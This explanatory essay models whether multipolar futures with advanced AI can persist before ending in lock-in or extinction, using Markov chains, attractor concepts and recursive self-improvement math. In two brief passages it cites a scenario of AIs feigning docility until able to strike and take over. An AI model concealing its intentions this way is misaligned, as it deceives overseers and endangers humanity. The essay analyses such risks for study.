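# Whether intermediate AI futures can last: the attractor-state argument

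## What the argument says and what its terms mean

According to the attractor-state argument, mixed futures with advanced AI, meaning those that are neither paradise nor ruin, are temporary stages on the way to something more final.

In one intermediate future, three governments and a few companies each run AI systems that outperform people at most kinds of work, and none of them can take the others' systems away. A treaty bans some military uses of AI but doesn't restrict other uses. Inspectors can enter some data centres. Every few years something goes badly wrong (for example, an AI system escapes from a test and cripples a port), and governments tighten the rules a little. No one dominates, and the situation could still change. Could that world still exist after 30, 100 or 1,000 years?

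A middle state is a world with advanced AI in which several actors share power, the future is still open, and serious problems persist. Muddling through is the view that the world will stay in middle states and cope with the problems as they come. It doesn't require any particular middle state to last. A treaty between the actors may lapse and one of them may lose power, as long as another middle state follows.

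The alternatives to an intermediate future are extinction and lock-in. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, for instance because everyone in power shares one set of values. In this argument, both are "extreme outcomes" because they are final, so a world that locked in mediocre values forever would count as extreme. The argument therefore differs from a related claim about value that *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, labels "Dichotomy" and disputes. Dichotomy is roughly the claim that the future will turn out either very good or nearly worthless, with little in between. A person can reject Dichotomy and still think that intermediate states cannot last.

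### The three premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The exit premise. In every year or decade there is some probability that the world leaves the middle states for an extreme outcome. This probability is the exit rate, and it does not fall towards zero fast enough for the middle to survive.
2. The one-way premise. The world cannot come back from lock-in or extinction.
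3. The no-stable-middle premise. No middle state corrects the forces that push the world out of it.

Therefore, as the time horizon lengthens, probability moves from the middle states to the extremes.

Together, the exit premise and the one-way premise imply that the probability of being in an intermediate future falls toward zero, however slowly, because the world can leave such a future but not return to one. If lock-in were reversible, a dictatorship that fell after two centuries would return the world to an intermediate future, and extinction would be the only permanent exit.

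The no-stable-middle premise gives a reason to think that the exit rate stays up. If the members of a world reliably banded together against any actor that got too far ahead, and got better at it with practice, they could lower the exit rate decade after decade, and the exit premise would fail. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain what drives the world out of the intermediate state and why nobody can stop it. One candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Another is a race in which the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. A slower candidate is selection among competitors, the basis of Raymond Arnold's evolutionary case against plural worlds.

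### Attractor, absorbing, transient

The argument's terms come from the mathematics of changing systems, and a marble on a tray is enough to explain them. The tray has hollows, ridges and a hole, and somebody keeps nudging the tray.

An attractor is a state, or set of states, to which a system returns after small disturbances. A hollow is an attractor for a marble resting at the bottom, because the marble rolls back after a small nudge. An absorbing state is one that the system never leaves once it enters, like a hole that the marble drops into and can't get out of. A transient state is one that the system will eventually leave for good.

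A state can be both an attractor and transient. The hollow is both if a jog will eventually throw the marble over the rim and down the hole. Until then, the marble keeps rolling back to the same spot, and someone who watched it for a month would call it stable.

The word "transient" also doesn't specify how soon a state will end. Suppose that a jog large enough to dislodge the marble has one chance in a thousand of arriving in any given year. The marble then has about a 97 per cent chance of still being on the tray after 30 years, about 90 per cent after 100 years, and about 37 per cent after 1,000. The marble will certainly leave the hollow eventually, but someone planning for the next century could mostly treat its place there as permanent. Much of the disagreement about middle states comes from confusing the claim that a state will end with the claim that it will end soon.

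Writers on the long-run future use "attractor" more loosely than this. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes attractor states as ones in which, after entering, "you tend to persist in them for a very long time (if not forever)". That is closer to "absorbing". The post explains the work of the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill, who seem to have reconsidered the word. Section headings in their paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) refer to "persistent states" where an earlier draft had "attractor states". The name of the attractor-state argument follows the loose usage. The argument needs the extremes to be absorbing, and whether the world also tends to move towards them from nearby is a separate question.

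Writers also sometimes use "absorbing" loosely. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post with discussion, uses the term strictly when it calls extinction an absorbing state, but it also includes the remark that a highly competent singleton is "also somewhat of an absorbing state". A singleton is a single decision-maker at the highest level, which no rival can challenge. In the strict sense, a state is absorbing only if it can never be left, so a singleton that might fall after ten thousand years is very stable but not absorbing. The one-way premise, as it stands, requires a state that is absorbing in the strict sense.

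### Four families of futures

The argument comes from *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), a philosophy paper that has little to do with AI in particular. Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families. He mostly uses extinction to mean dying out without any continuation, over a horizon of about a hundred thousand years. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds without ever dying out or breaking through to something new. In a plateau, technology stays near its present level, or rises moderately above it and then stops. Posthumanity covers futures in which the human condition changes radically.

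Recurrent collapse and plateau are the middle families. In both, civilisation stays within a fairly narrow band of technological development, and Bostrom argues that both become less likely over longer time frames.

He argues that recurrent collapse would need an unusual cause. It must be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that foresee it and have a realistic chance to prepare, yet too weak ever to wipe out the species. Some mechanism would have to keep civilisation between these limits. Even if one exists, each cycle carries some chance of a breakout, upwards or downwards, so the pattern is certain to end eventually unless that chance shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

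He argues against the plateau with his Technological Completion Conjecture: if research and development do not effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares this to pouring sand into a box. Where you pour determines which corner fills first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. A permanent plateau therefore needs an explanation, and he considers the possible ones. Physical law does not appear to rule out further progress. Difficulty alone delays progress without stopping it, provided the work breaks down into feasible steps. A barrier of complexity would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and every other route at once.

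The remaining possibility is that humanity chooses to stop. For that to work, enough people would have to want to stop, and the ban would have to bind every country and underground movement for tens of thousands of years. The means of enforcement also must not transform the human condition, which would be hard to avoid if they were global surveillance or mind control technologies.

Bostrom does allow the plateau "a bit more staying power" than recurrent collapse, because a plateau is compatible with complete stasis. A very stable political system might use surveillance and population control simply to preserve itself. In the terms set out above, that would be lock-in, which is an extreme state. The plateau family therefore includes both middle and extreme states, and some of the probability that Bostrom assigns to it belongs with the extremes.

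Posthumanity also matches lock-in only loosely. By his definition, a world is posthuman if it meets any one of several conditions: more than a trillion people, a life expectancy above 500 years, a large share of the population with cognitive capacities far beyond the present human maximum, near-complete control by most people over what they perceive, psychological suffering as a rare event, or some other change of comparable depth. A world of more than a trillion people under one benevolent ruler would qualify. So would a world of a dozen AI powers that quarrelled over treaties they only partly kept, if their citizens lived for 600 years, and that world is a middle state. He also grants that a posthuman civilisation could revert to a human condition, though the yearly chance of reverting might decline. Posthumanity as a whole is thus neither final nor a single outcome, so his prediction that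 either it or extinction will prevail in the long run is not a prediction of lock-in or extinction.

The cumulative probability of extinction can only rise with time, but in the paper Bostrom also gives reasons why the yearly risk might fall steeply after a critical period. Humanity might by then have self-sustaining colonies in space or a superintelligence that plans ahead, or the most dangerous inventions might already have been made. If the risk of lock-in fell in the same way, the exit premise would be in doubt.

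### Two futures or five

AI gives the push out of the middle a more definite mechanism. In a 2008 book chapter, which readers tracked down in the LessWrong thread *Reuben Adams's Shortform*, Eliezer Yudkowsky described modern civilisation as unstable, "like a pen precariously balanced on its tip". Smarter systems can more easily make themselves smarter, so a slight tilt feeds on itself. Unlike the marble in its hollow, which stays there until a rare hard jog, the pen has nothing holding it up. Anyone who accepts this comparison therefore accepts that the intermediate state will end soon, as well as that it will end.

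Dickens (2026), in *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, makes a recent version of the argument in a debate among animal advocates. He argues against campaigners who expect powerful AI to make cultivated meat cheap but also expect farm lobbies to keep obstructing it much as they do now. He thinks only two futures are plausible. Either AI progress slows, because it hits a natural limit or because civilisation chooses to stop, or superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange, with digital minds, molecular nanotechnology and self-replicating probes. He sees no plausible intermediate future in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming persists.

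Dickens argues that an AI that can do whatever people can do, only faster and better, would do campaigning and policy work as well as laboratory research. He sees no obvious mechanism by which the politics of 2026 would still matter afterwards. He borrows an illustration from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which AIs run a hundred times faster than people and something like 500 years of technological development might fit into five. Even if AI stalled at the level of a 99th-percentile human, Dickens expects unemployment close to 100 per cent.

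A commenter called titotal objected that this picture assumes every proposed technology will arrive soon after AGI, meaning AI with general human-level ability. titotal suggested that someone in 1965 might have been baffled to hear of a future with immensely powerful pocket computers in which no astronaut had gone beyond the Moon. Dickens replied that he rejects only the forecast that AI will revolutionise technology but leave the rest of society unchanged. He agrees that AGI may not come soon, and he finds it reasonable to decline to predict something so unpredictable.

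Dickens's claim excludes one kind of intermediate future, in which technology is transformed but politics stays familiar. It does not exclude the future with bickering AI powers and 600-year-old citizens. His halted world might also be an intermediate state, if the halt leaves several powers in place and the future open. The full attractor-state argument also requires that the strange futures settle into something permanent and that the halt cannot last.

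Those who expect the world to muddle through often start from friction. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Human life in a post-AGI world*, argues that human bottlenecks are slow, and recalls that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well. He doesn't expect strong AI to take as long, but he dismisses the idea of rebuilding everything in a year or two. On its own, this argument bears on how soon an intermediate future will end, not on whether it will. The same is true of *A Medium Scenario*, in which Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez (2025) call a future "medium" when AI has large effects but stops short of superintelligence. They judged it nearly certain that AI would have effects at least that large within five to ten years, which leaves room for superintelligence as well. Their scenario covers a few years in an intermediate world, where AI agents take over most office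 work while gains in raw intelligence become harder and harder to achieve.

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes three worlds in which civilisation carries on in recognisable form. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls, perhaps because the cost of better and more reliable systems rises too fast, and AI, like nuclear power, proves useful but falls far short of its early promise. In Futurama, AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one. It does many experts' tasks at a small fraction of the cost, people still use it as a tool, and the results are on the whole very good. AI-Dystopia rests on similar technical assumptions but turns out badly, with mass surveillance, lost jobs and a tiny enriched elite. Aaronson and Barak note that people might disagree about whether a given future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

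In their other two worlds, AI improves itself at an accelerating pace and no longer needs human data or human-supplied hardware. In Singularia, the AIs act like benevolent gods toward people. In Paperclipalypse, they are hostile or indifferent to people, and humanity dies out.

Aaronson and Barak present the five worlds as extreme cases and assign them no probabilities. They expect that reality might be a mixture, and say that humanity could shift from one world to another over time. Paperclipalypse is extinction, and Singularia would be lock-in if the rule of the gods were permanent. Futurama is the clearest middle state. AI-Dystopia is harder to classify. An unequal, heavily watched society remains a middle state as long as somebody can still overturn it, but Aaronson and Barak add that AI would take away people's ability to refuse or subvert orders, and it is not obvious who would overturn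 the society without that ability.

In their Futurama, regulators would use antitrust and open-science rules to stop power from concentrating, which would keep the world from becoming AI-Dystopia. The no-stable-middle premise denies that such a correcting force exists. But their account of Paperclipalypse includes AIs that pretend to be docile tools, like those in Futurama, until conditions are right for them to strike. People in that world could believe for years that they were muddling through.

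## How to write the argument as a model and work out how long a middle state lasts

How long a middle state could last depends on a few probabilities, and a small model can show which of them matter. An absorbing Markov chain fits the attractor-state argument. A Markov chain is a list of states with the probability of moving from each state to each of the others in one time step. Those probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there. The chain is absorbing if it has at least one absorbing state, which the system can't leave once it enters, and if every other state can lead to an absorbing state in one or more steps.

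LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, introduces the idea with a drunk man on a street with five corners. His home is at corner 0 and a bar is at corner 4. From corners 1, 2 and 3 he walks one block left or right with equal probability. Once he reaches home or the bar, he stays there. If he starts at corner 2, he walks four blocks on average and is equally likely to end up in either place. From corner 1 he walks three blocks on average and gets home three times out of four. For a world with advanced AI, we want to calculate the same two things, which are how long it spends in intermediate states on average and how likely it is to end up in each permanent state.

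### A worked example with invented numbers

This example model has four states, and each step lasts a decade. Two are middle states, both multipolar, meaning that several actors hold power that none can take from the others. In the unregulated state, nobody restrains what these actors do with AI. In the regulated state, they enforce some common rules. The other two states are lock-in and extinction. The probabilities below are invented to show the method and are not forecasts.

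| From | To unregulated | To regulated | To lock-in | To extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Regulated | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Lock-in | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This table includes all three premises. The world has a 15 per cent chance per decade of leaving the middle from the unregulated state and a 6 per cent chance from the regulated one, and these rates never fall. The 1s in the last two rows make lock-in and extinction permanent. The table has no other middle state with an exit rate of zero, where the world could stay permanently.

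If the model starts in the unregulated state, the first row gives the probabilities after one decade. The chance of being unregulated after two decades is 0.70 × 0.70 (staying unregulated both times) plus 0.15 × 0.10 (adopting rules and then losing them), or 0.505. Repeating this calculation gives the following percentages.

| Years | Unregulated | Regulated | Middle, total | Lock-in | Extinction |
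|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 15 | 85 | 8 | 7 |
| 30 | 38 | 27 | 65 | 19 | 16 |
| 50 | 23 | 28 | 51 | 27 | 22 |
| 100 | 11 | 20 | 31 | 39 | 30 |

After 1,000 years, the chance of still being in the middle is about 1 in 14,000.

We can find the average time in the middle by solving two equations, without running the model indefinitely. Let u be the average number of decades left in the middle for a world that is now unregulated, and r the same for a regulated world. An unregulated world spends one decade as it is, then has a 70 per cent chance of staying unregulated, with an average of u decades left, and a 15 per cent chance of becoming regulated, with an average of r left. So u = 1 + 0.70u + 0.15r, and by the same reasoning r = 1 + 0.10u + 0.84r. Solving these gives u ≈ 9.4 and r ≈ 12.1, or about 94 years from an unregulated start and 121 from a regulated one.

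With more than two middle states it is easier to use matrices, which are just blocks of the transition table. LibreTexts uses Q for the block of moves between middle states (here the numbers 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.84) and R for the block of moves from middle states to final ones. I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. The result needed is

N = (I − Q)⁻¹ = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …

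The expected number of decades spent in each middle state is the chance of being in that state now, plus the chance of being there after one decade, after two, and so on for ever. From an unregulated start, the expected times are 4.85 decades in the unregulated state and 4.55 in the regulated one, which add up to the same 94 years.

The final shares are

B = (I − Q)⁻¹R

which means multiplying the expected decades in each middle state by the chance per decade of a given exit from it, and adding up. For lock-in this is 4.85 × 0.08 + 4.55 × 0.04, or 57 per cent. For extinction it is 4.85 × 0.07 + 4.55 × 0.02, or 43 per cent.

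The average of 94 years is somewhat misleading, because it is raised by a minority of possible histories in which the middle state lasts for centuries. The chance that the world has left the middle state passes one half soon after year 50. Any estimate of a middle state's expected duration should include this halfway point too.

It also helps to vary the inputs. Halving every exit probability, and adding the difference to the probability of staying in the current state, raises the average time in the middle from 94 years to about 196. The final split hardly changes, at 58 per cent lock-in and 42 per cent extinction. Making every exit less likely in equal proportion therefore lengthens the middle state but has little effect on how it ends, because that depends on the ratio between the exit rates. The extra time would improve the outcome only if people used it to change that ratio.

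### What makes the exit certain

LibreTexts proves that an absorbing chain always ends in an absorbing, or final, state by taking a number of steps, m, large enough that a final state can be reached from every middle state within m steps. Let p be the largest chance, over all the middle states, of not having reached a final state after m steps. Since every middle state has a route to a final one, p is less than 1. The chance of still being in a middle state is at most p² after 2m steps and p³ after 3m, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. In the worked example, the world has at least a 6 per cent chance of leaving the middle states in any decade, whichever one it is in, so its chance of still being in one after n decades is at most 0.94ⁿ.

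The proof doesn't depend on any force that drives the system out. *Markov Chains*, a version of the same textbook chapter that includes its introduction, describes an example from genetics called the stepping-stone model. Each square on a board has one of several colours. At every step, a randomly chosen square takes on the colour of one of its eight neighbours, also chosen at random. No colour has any advantage. Territories form and their borders shift back and forth, but with probability one a single colour eventually covers the whole board. At any moment, a colour's chance of doing so equals its current share of the squares. Luck alone is enough to end plurality here, because a colour that has died out can't come back. A defender of the attractor-state argument can therefore show that the middle state ends without a mechanism such as recursive self-improvement, but needs one to show that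 it ends soon or that people can't lower the exit rate.

The proof assumes that the probabilities never change, so the main way to avoid its conclusion is to lower the exit rate over time. Suppose the exit rate is r₁ in the first decade, r₂ in the second, and so on, with each rate below 1 and the decades independent of one another. The chance that the middle state lasts n decades is then the product (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ). It has a positive chance of lasting for ever exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite.

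Each factor 1 − r is at most e^(−r), so the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the rates, and that bound goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, then after some decade the remaining rates add up to less than one half. The chance of leaving the middle state after that decade is at most the sum of those remaining rates, so a world that is still in that state has at least an even chance of never leaving. The earlier decades reduce that chance, but they can't reduce it to zero, because there are finitely many of them and no rate equals 1.

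This condition makes precise the "quickly enough" in Bostrom's argument against recurrent collapse, and the same mathematics applies to a world of AI powers. A rate that falls towards zero does not necessarily meet the condition, as three invented schedules show.

| Exit rate per decade | Still in the middle after 100 years | After 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% in every decade | 20% | about 1 in 11 million | 0 |
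| 15%, 7.5%, 5%, 3.75% … (15% divided by the number of the decade) | 63% | 45% | 0 |
| 15%, 10.5%, 7.35% … (30% lower each decade) | 60% | 59% | 59% |

If the rate falls by 30 per cent each decade, the rates add up to only 0.5, and most of the danger is over within a century. If the rate is instead 15 per cent divided by the number of the decade, it also shrinks towards zero, but the sum grows without limit, so the middle state is certain to end eventually. Even so, it has a 16 per cent chance of lasting a million years, and for about the first 150 years it is at least as likely to survive as the middle state that may last for ever. For the next century, how quickly the rate falls in the early decades therefore matters much more than whether the sum is finite.

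Nobody knows the exit rate, and this uncertainty can make a constant rate look as if it is falling. *Markov Chains* has an exercise that illustrates this. A friend picks one of two coins at random, a fair one and one with heads on both sides, and tosses it repeatedly. After one head, the chance that the next toss is also a head is five in six. After two heads, it is nine in ten. The coin has not changed, but each head makes it more likely that she picked the two-headed one.

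In the same way, suppose that the exit rate is fixed for ever and is equally likely to be 15 per cent or 1 per cent per decade. The best estimate of the rate is 8 per cent for the first decade, but it falls to 3.5 per cent if the world is still in the middle state after a century, even though nobody has become any better at governing AI. The chance that the middle state lasts the century is 55 per cent, not the 43 per cent that comes from applying the 8 per cent rate ten times. Anyone who gives a 10 per cent probability to an exit rate of exactly zero must also give at least a 10 per cent probability to the middle state lasting for ever. Only someone who is certain that the middle state isn't stable can be certain that it will end, and that is a strong claim to make about any political arrangement.

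### What changes if lock-in leaks

Suppose the original table stays the same, except that lock-in has a 5 per cent chance per decade of failing and returning the world to the unregulated state. Extinction is then the only absorbing state, so the probability of eventually reaching it is 100 per cent. The earlier 57 per cent probability of ending in lock-in depended on the 1 in the lock-in row, which assumes that lock-in never fails.

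A small leak makes little difference over a century. After 100 years, this world has a 38 per cent chance of being in the middle, 30 per cent of being locked in and 32 per cent of being extinct, compared with 31, 39 and 30 per cent without the leak. Extinction arrives after about 480 years on average, of which the world spends about 220 in middle states and 265 locked in. Over thousands of years, then, the argument with a leak predicts only extinction, whereas without one it predicts either extinction or lock-in. Whether real lock-ins would leak is a question for evidence outside the model.

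An abrupt change is not necessarily permanent. In *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence*, Bramson (2008) uses Markov models to define the terms in the title exactly, and he rejects the idea that a tipping point must be a point of no return. In his example, a climate model, rising carbon dioxide melts the glaciers, but they can form again if carbon dioxide later falls below a threshold, which may differ from the one at which they melted. A sudden seizure of power by one AI developer could be a tipping point in this sense and still be reversible.

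He also proposes measuring how open a future is by counting the final outcomes the system can still reach from each state. This number can fall as the system moves but never rise. In the original table it is two for both middle states and one for lock-in, so entering lock-in rules out one outcome. With the leak, extinction is the only final outcome, so the number is one for every state and entering lock-in rules out nothing. The count covers only final outcomes, so it leaves out something like two centuries under a dictatorship, even though they would matter a good deal to the people who lived through them.

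### What changes if nothing is final

Extinction is permanent, so to remove the last absorbing state we have to assume that it never happens and that the worst outcome is a collapse from which civilisation recovers, as in Bostrom's recurrent-collapse family. If the collapsed world has a 10 per cent chance per decade of returning to the unregulated state, and we keep the 5 per cent leak from lock-in, the world leaves and returns to every state again and again.

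Princeton LIPS's *The Fundamental Matrix of a Finite Markov Chain* explains that the probabilities in chains of this kind settle to fixed values after many steps. The starting point then no longer matters. With these numbers, the world in the long run spends roughly 37 per cent of the time in middle states, 45 per cent in lock-in and 17 per cent in collapse. Starting from the unregulated state, it takes about 240 years on average to reach lock-in for the first time.

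Lock-in has the largest share because the world is slow to leave it. If the chance of leaving doubles to 10 per cent per decade, lock-in's share drops to 29 per cent and the middle's rises to 48 per cent, even though the world is no less likely to enter lock-in. Making dictatorships easier to end, as well as preventing them, could therefore increase the time the world spends in open, plural conditions.

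In a circulating world, the attractor-state argument's conclusion doesn't follow, because the world never leaves the middle for good. Bostrom observes more generally that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must either settle into one of them for ever or start repeating itself. In such a system, muddling through for ever would mean either repeating a cycle or staying in a middle state that had stopped changing.

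### Attractors that are not final

Even if the extremes are attractors, the world will not necessarily end up in one, because an attractor only pulls in a system that is close enough, and a middle state can be an attractor too. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) sets out the relevant ideas for a society of people and AI systems that keep adapting to one another. Such a society may have several equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour in which no actor can do better by changing course alone. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the actors' adaptation leads to it. In the marble-and-tray picture, the basin is the slope around a hollow.

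Random shocks eventually knock the marble out of any hollow, so what matters is how often they do so. Trivedi and colleagues call an equilibrium stochastically stable if the system still spends a positive share of its time there in the long run as the shocks become vanishingly small.

Suppose the tray has two hollows and no hole. The marble leaves the shallow hollow only if two hard jogs happen in the same year, and the deep one only if three do. If each jog has an independent chance of 1 in 10 per year, the marble stays in the shallow hollow for 100 years on average and in the deep one for 1,000. Over the long run it spends about 91 per cent of its time in the deep hollow. If each jog has a chance of only 1 in 100, that share rises to 99 per cent. It approaches 100 per cent as the jogs become rarer still, so only the deep hollow is stochastically stable.

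With the rarer jogs, however, a marble that starts in the shallow hollow stays there for 10,000 years on average. Each extra jog needed to escape multiplies the wait by 100, so the wait grows exponentially with the depth of the hollow. Rarer jogs make it more certain where the marble will end up, but it takes longer to get there. Similarly, Trivedi and colleagues note that for some kinds of adaptation, the time needed to reach the stochastically stable equilibrium grows exponentially with the size of the population. They warn that a society could be stuck in a harmful equilibrium for a very long time, but the same applies to a tolerable middle state. Even if lock-in were the deeper hollow, a world in a shallow one might stay there longer than anyone plans for.

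These long waits depend on the jogs being independent. Suppose that a single event, such as a war, could deliver all the jogs at once, and that it has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year. Then the marble will stay for no more than about 500 years on average, however deep the hollow is. A middle state that needs six separate safeguards to fail is therefore less safe than it looks if one cause could disable all six. Some pushes are also not random. Trivedi and colleagues treat the deployment of a powerful AI system as an intervention that can move a society from one basin to another, and its timing and scale may determine which basin. Such a deployment could push a society out of its hollow even if the society is well protected against accidents.

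### How the drawing of the states affects the verdict

All these results depend on which worlds we group as one state. In the original table, a spell in the unregulated state lasts 33 years on average and a spell in the regulated state about 62. The middle as a whole lasts 94 years from an unregulated start, longer than either, because moving between the two middle states doesn't count as leaving. Bramson proves more generally that, over one step, the chance of remaining within a set of states is at least as high as the average chance of staying put in its members. Here the averages are 89.5 per cent for the set and 77 per cent for its members.

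Muddling through means staying somewhere in the set of middle states, so evidence that particular arrangements are short-lived doesn't refute it. Bostrom's case against his middle families is strong partly because it covers only a narrow band of technological development, and a world can develop far beyond that band and still be in a middle state.

However, a broader definition of the middle makes the claim that it will last easier to defend but less significant. If the middle includes every world that is not strictly absorbing, even a tyranny that falls after 10,000 years counts as a middle state. The modeler therefore has to set the boundary before estimating the probabilities and not move it afterward.

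Merging states can also create a misleading trend. If we treat the two middle states of the example as a single "middle", the chance of leaving it is 15 per cent in the first decade, 13 per cent in the second and about 9 per cent by the tenth. Every probability in the table is fixed, but the chance falls because a world that has stayed in the middle for longer is more likely to be in the safer, regulated state. An observer might wrongly conclude that the world was learning to manage AI. The chance levels off just below 9 per cent per decade and doesn't approach zero, so this kind of decline doesn't allow the middle to last indefinitely.

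The modeller also chooses what counts as a difference between two states. Bramson illustrates this with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which 50 agents of two types live on a board of 64 squares and move if they are unhappy with their neighbours. The modeller can record where each agent lives, or only whether each agent is happy. If an unhappy agent moves and is still unhappy, the state changes under the first method but not under the second.

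In a world with advanced AI, the aspects that people fail to record may decide how it ends. Bramson uses "basin of attraction" for the states from which a given ending is already certain, and he notes that a system may spend a long time in a basin before it reaches that ending. Aaronson and Barak imagine AIs that behave like docile tools until they are able to strike, which would put the world in such a basin. An observer who tracked treaties, companies and laws, but not the AIs' intentions, would record the same middle state as in a world where no ending was yet certain, and would assign both worlds the same exit rate.

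## How to test whether self-improving AI forces the world out of the middle

People who expect the exit rate to stay high most often give recursive self-improvement as the reason. They claim both that AI systems doing AI research will make progress faster and faster and that this progress will drive the world into lock-in or extinction. The growth figures that AI companies publish are relevant to the first claim, but they aren't enough to test the second.

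### The condition for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual task. Those machines would design better ones still, and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the explosion might not follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

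In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats the speed at which a system gains intelligence as the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. Once the system supplies most of that effort itself, progress speeds up as long as its intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of improving it further.

A one-line equation shows how much faster it has to grow:

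dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the unit of time. The exponent r is the strength of the feedback (not the exit rate). Each time capability doubles, the ratio of effort to difficulty, and therefore the speed, is multiplied by 2ʳ. Any r above 0 meets Bostrom's condition, because the speed rises. But if r is 0.5, the speed rises by only 41 per cent while capability doubles, so the next doubling takes longer. Doublings get shorter only if r is above 1.

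Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it. If the first takes a year, the times are as follows.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 42 months | about 20 years |

At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, and infinitely many of them would fit into 7.7 years. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) prove more generally that capability reaches infinity in finite time if the exponent stays above 1, and can't do so if the exponent is 1 or less and the multiplier stays bounded. Power supplies and data connections are finite, so r can stay above 1 only temporarily. The effect on the world depends on how far capability rises before r drops.

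These cases are hard to tell apart from early data. The first three doublings take 2.6 years at r = 1.2, 3 years at r = 1 and 3.5 years at r = 0.8, and noise in the benchmarks could easily hide differences of that size.

### What bottlenecks do to r

Cunningham and colleagues apply the same condition to algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. They get r by adding two kinds of feedback. The first is that past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this effect alone leaves r well below 1. The second is that better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then does more research.

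The strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent better algorithms make AI 2 per cent more capable, and that 1 per cent more capability brings 0.3 per cent more discoveries. The loop's strength is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If past discoveries contribute another 0.5, the total, r, is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Now suppose that the AI systems produce more ideas than the company has chips to test, so that 1 per cent more capability brings only 0.1 per cent more discoveries. Then r falls to 0.7 and progress slows, even though the AI systems are as capable as before.

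Chips for experiments could well become such a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs. Good training data, or human judgement about which ideas are worth trying, could also run short. Some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs, so they are of little use until somebody builds data centres big enough for those runs.

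AI may also help with some parts of the work and not others. If two stages of training each use half of the computing power, eliminating the computing needed for one of them only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts". For example, if r is 1.2 for the first five doublings and 0.8 afterwards, the doubling time shrinks from 12 months to about 7 and then lengthens to 12 again, and ten doublings take 7.7 years. Halfway through, an observer would see growth accelerating as it would in an explosion.

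Revenue can have the opposite effect. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data, creating another feedback loop. This loop is slower than a software-only loop because it depends on construction and power generation.

### The evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of which side of the threshold AI research is on. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as do the staff and computing power devoted to research, so a given percentage increase in research effort yields the same percentage increase in efficiency. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their data, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15 per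 cent.

To see whether the productivity gain per point reaches the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

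Other plausible estimates would reverse the result. The highest estimate the paper lists is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still only triple, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent per point, and 9 per cent would exceed it. Faster growth in research inputs raises the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

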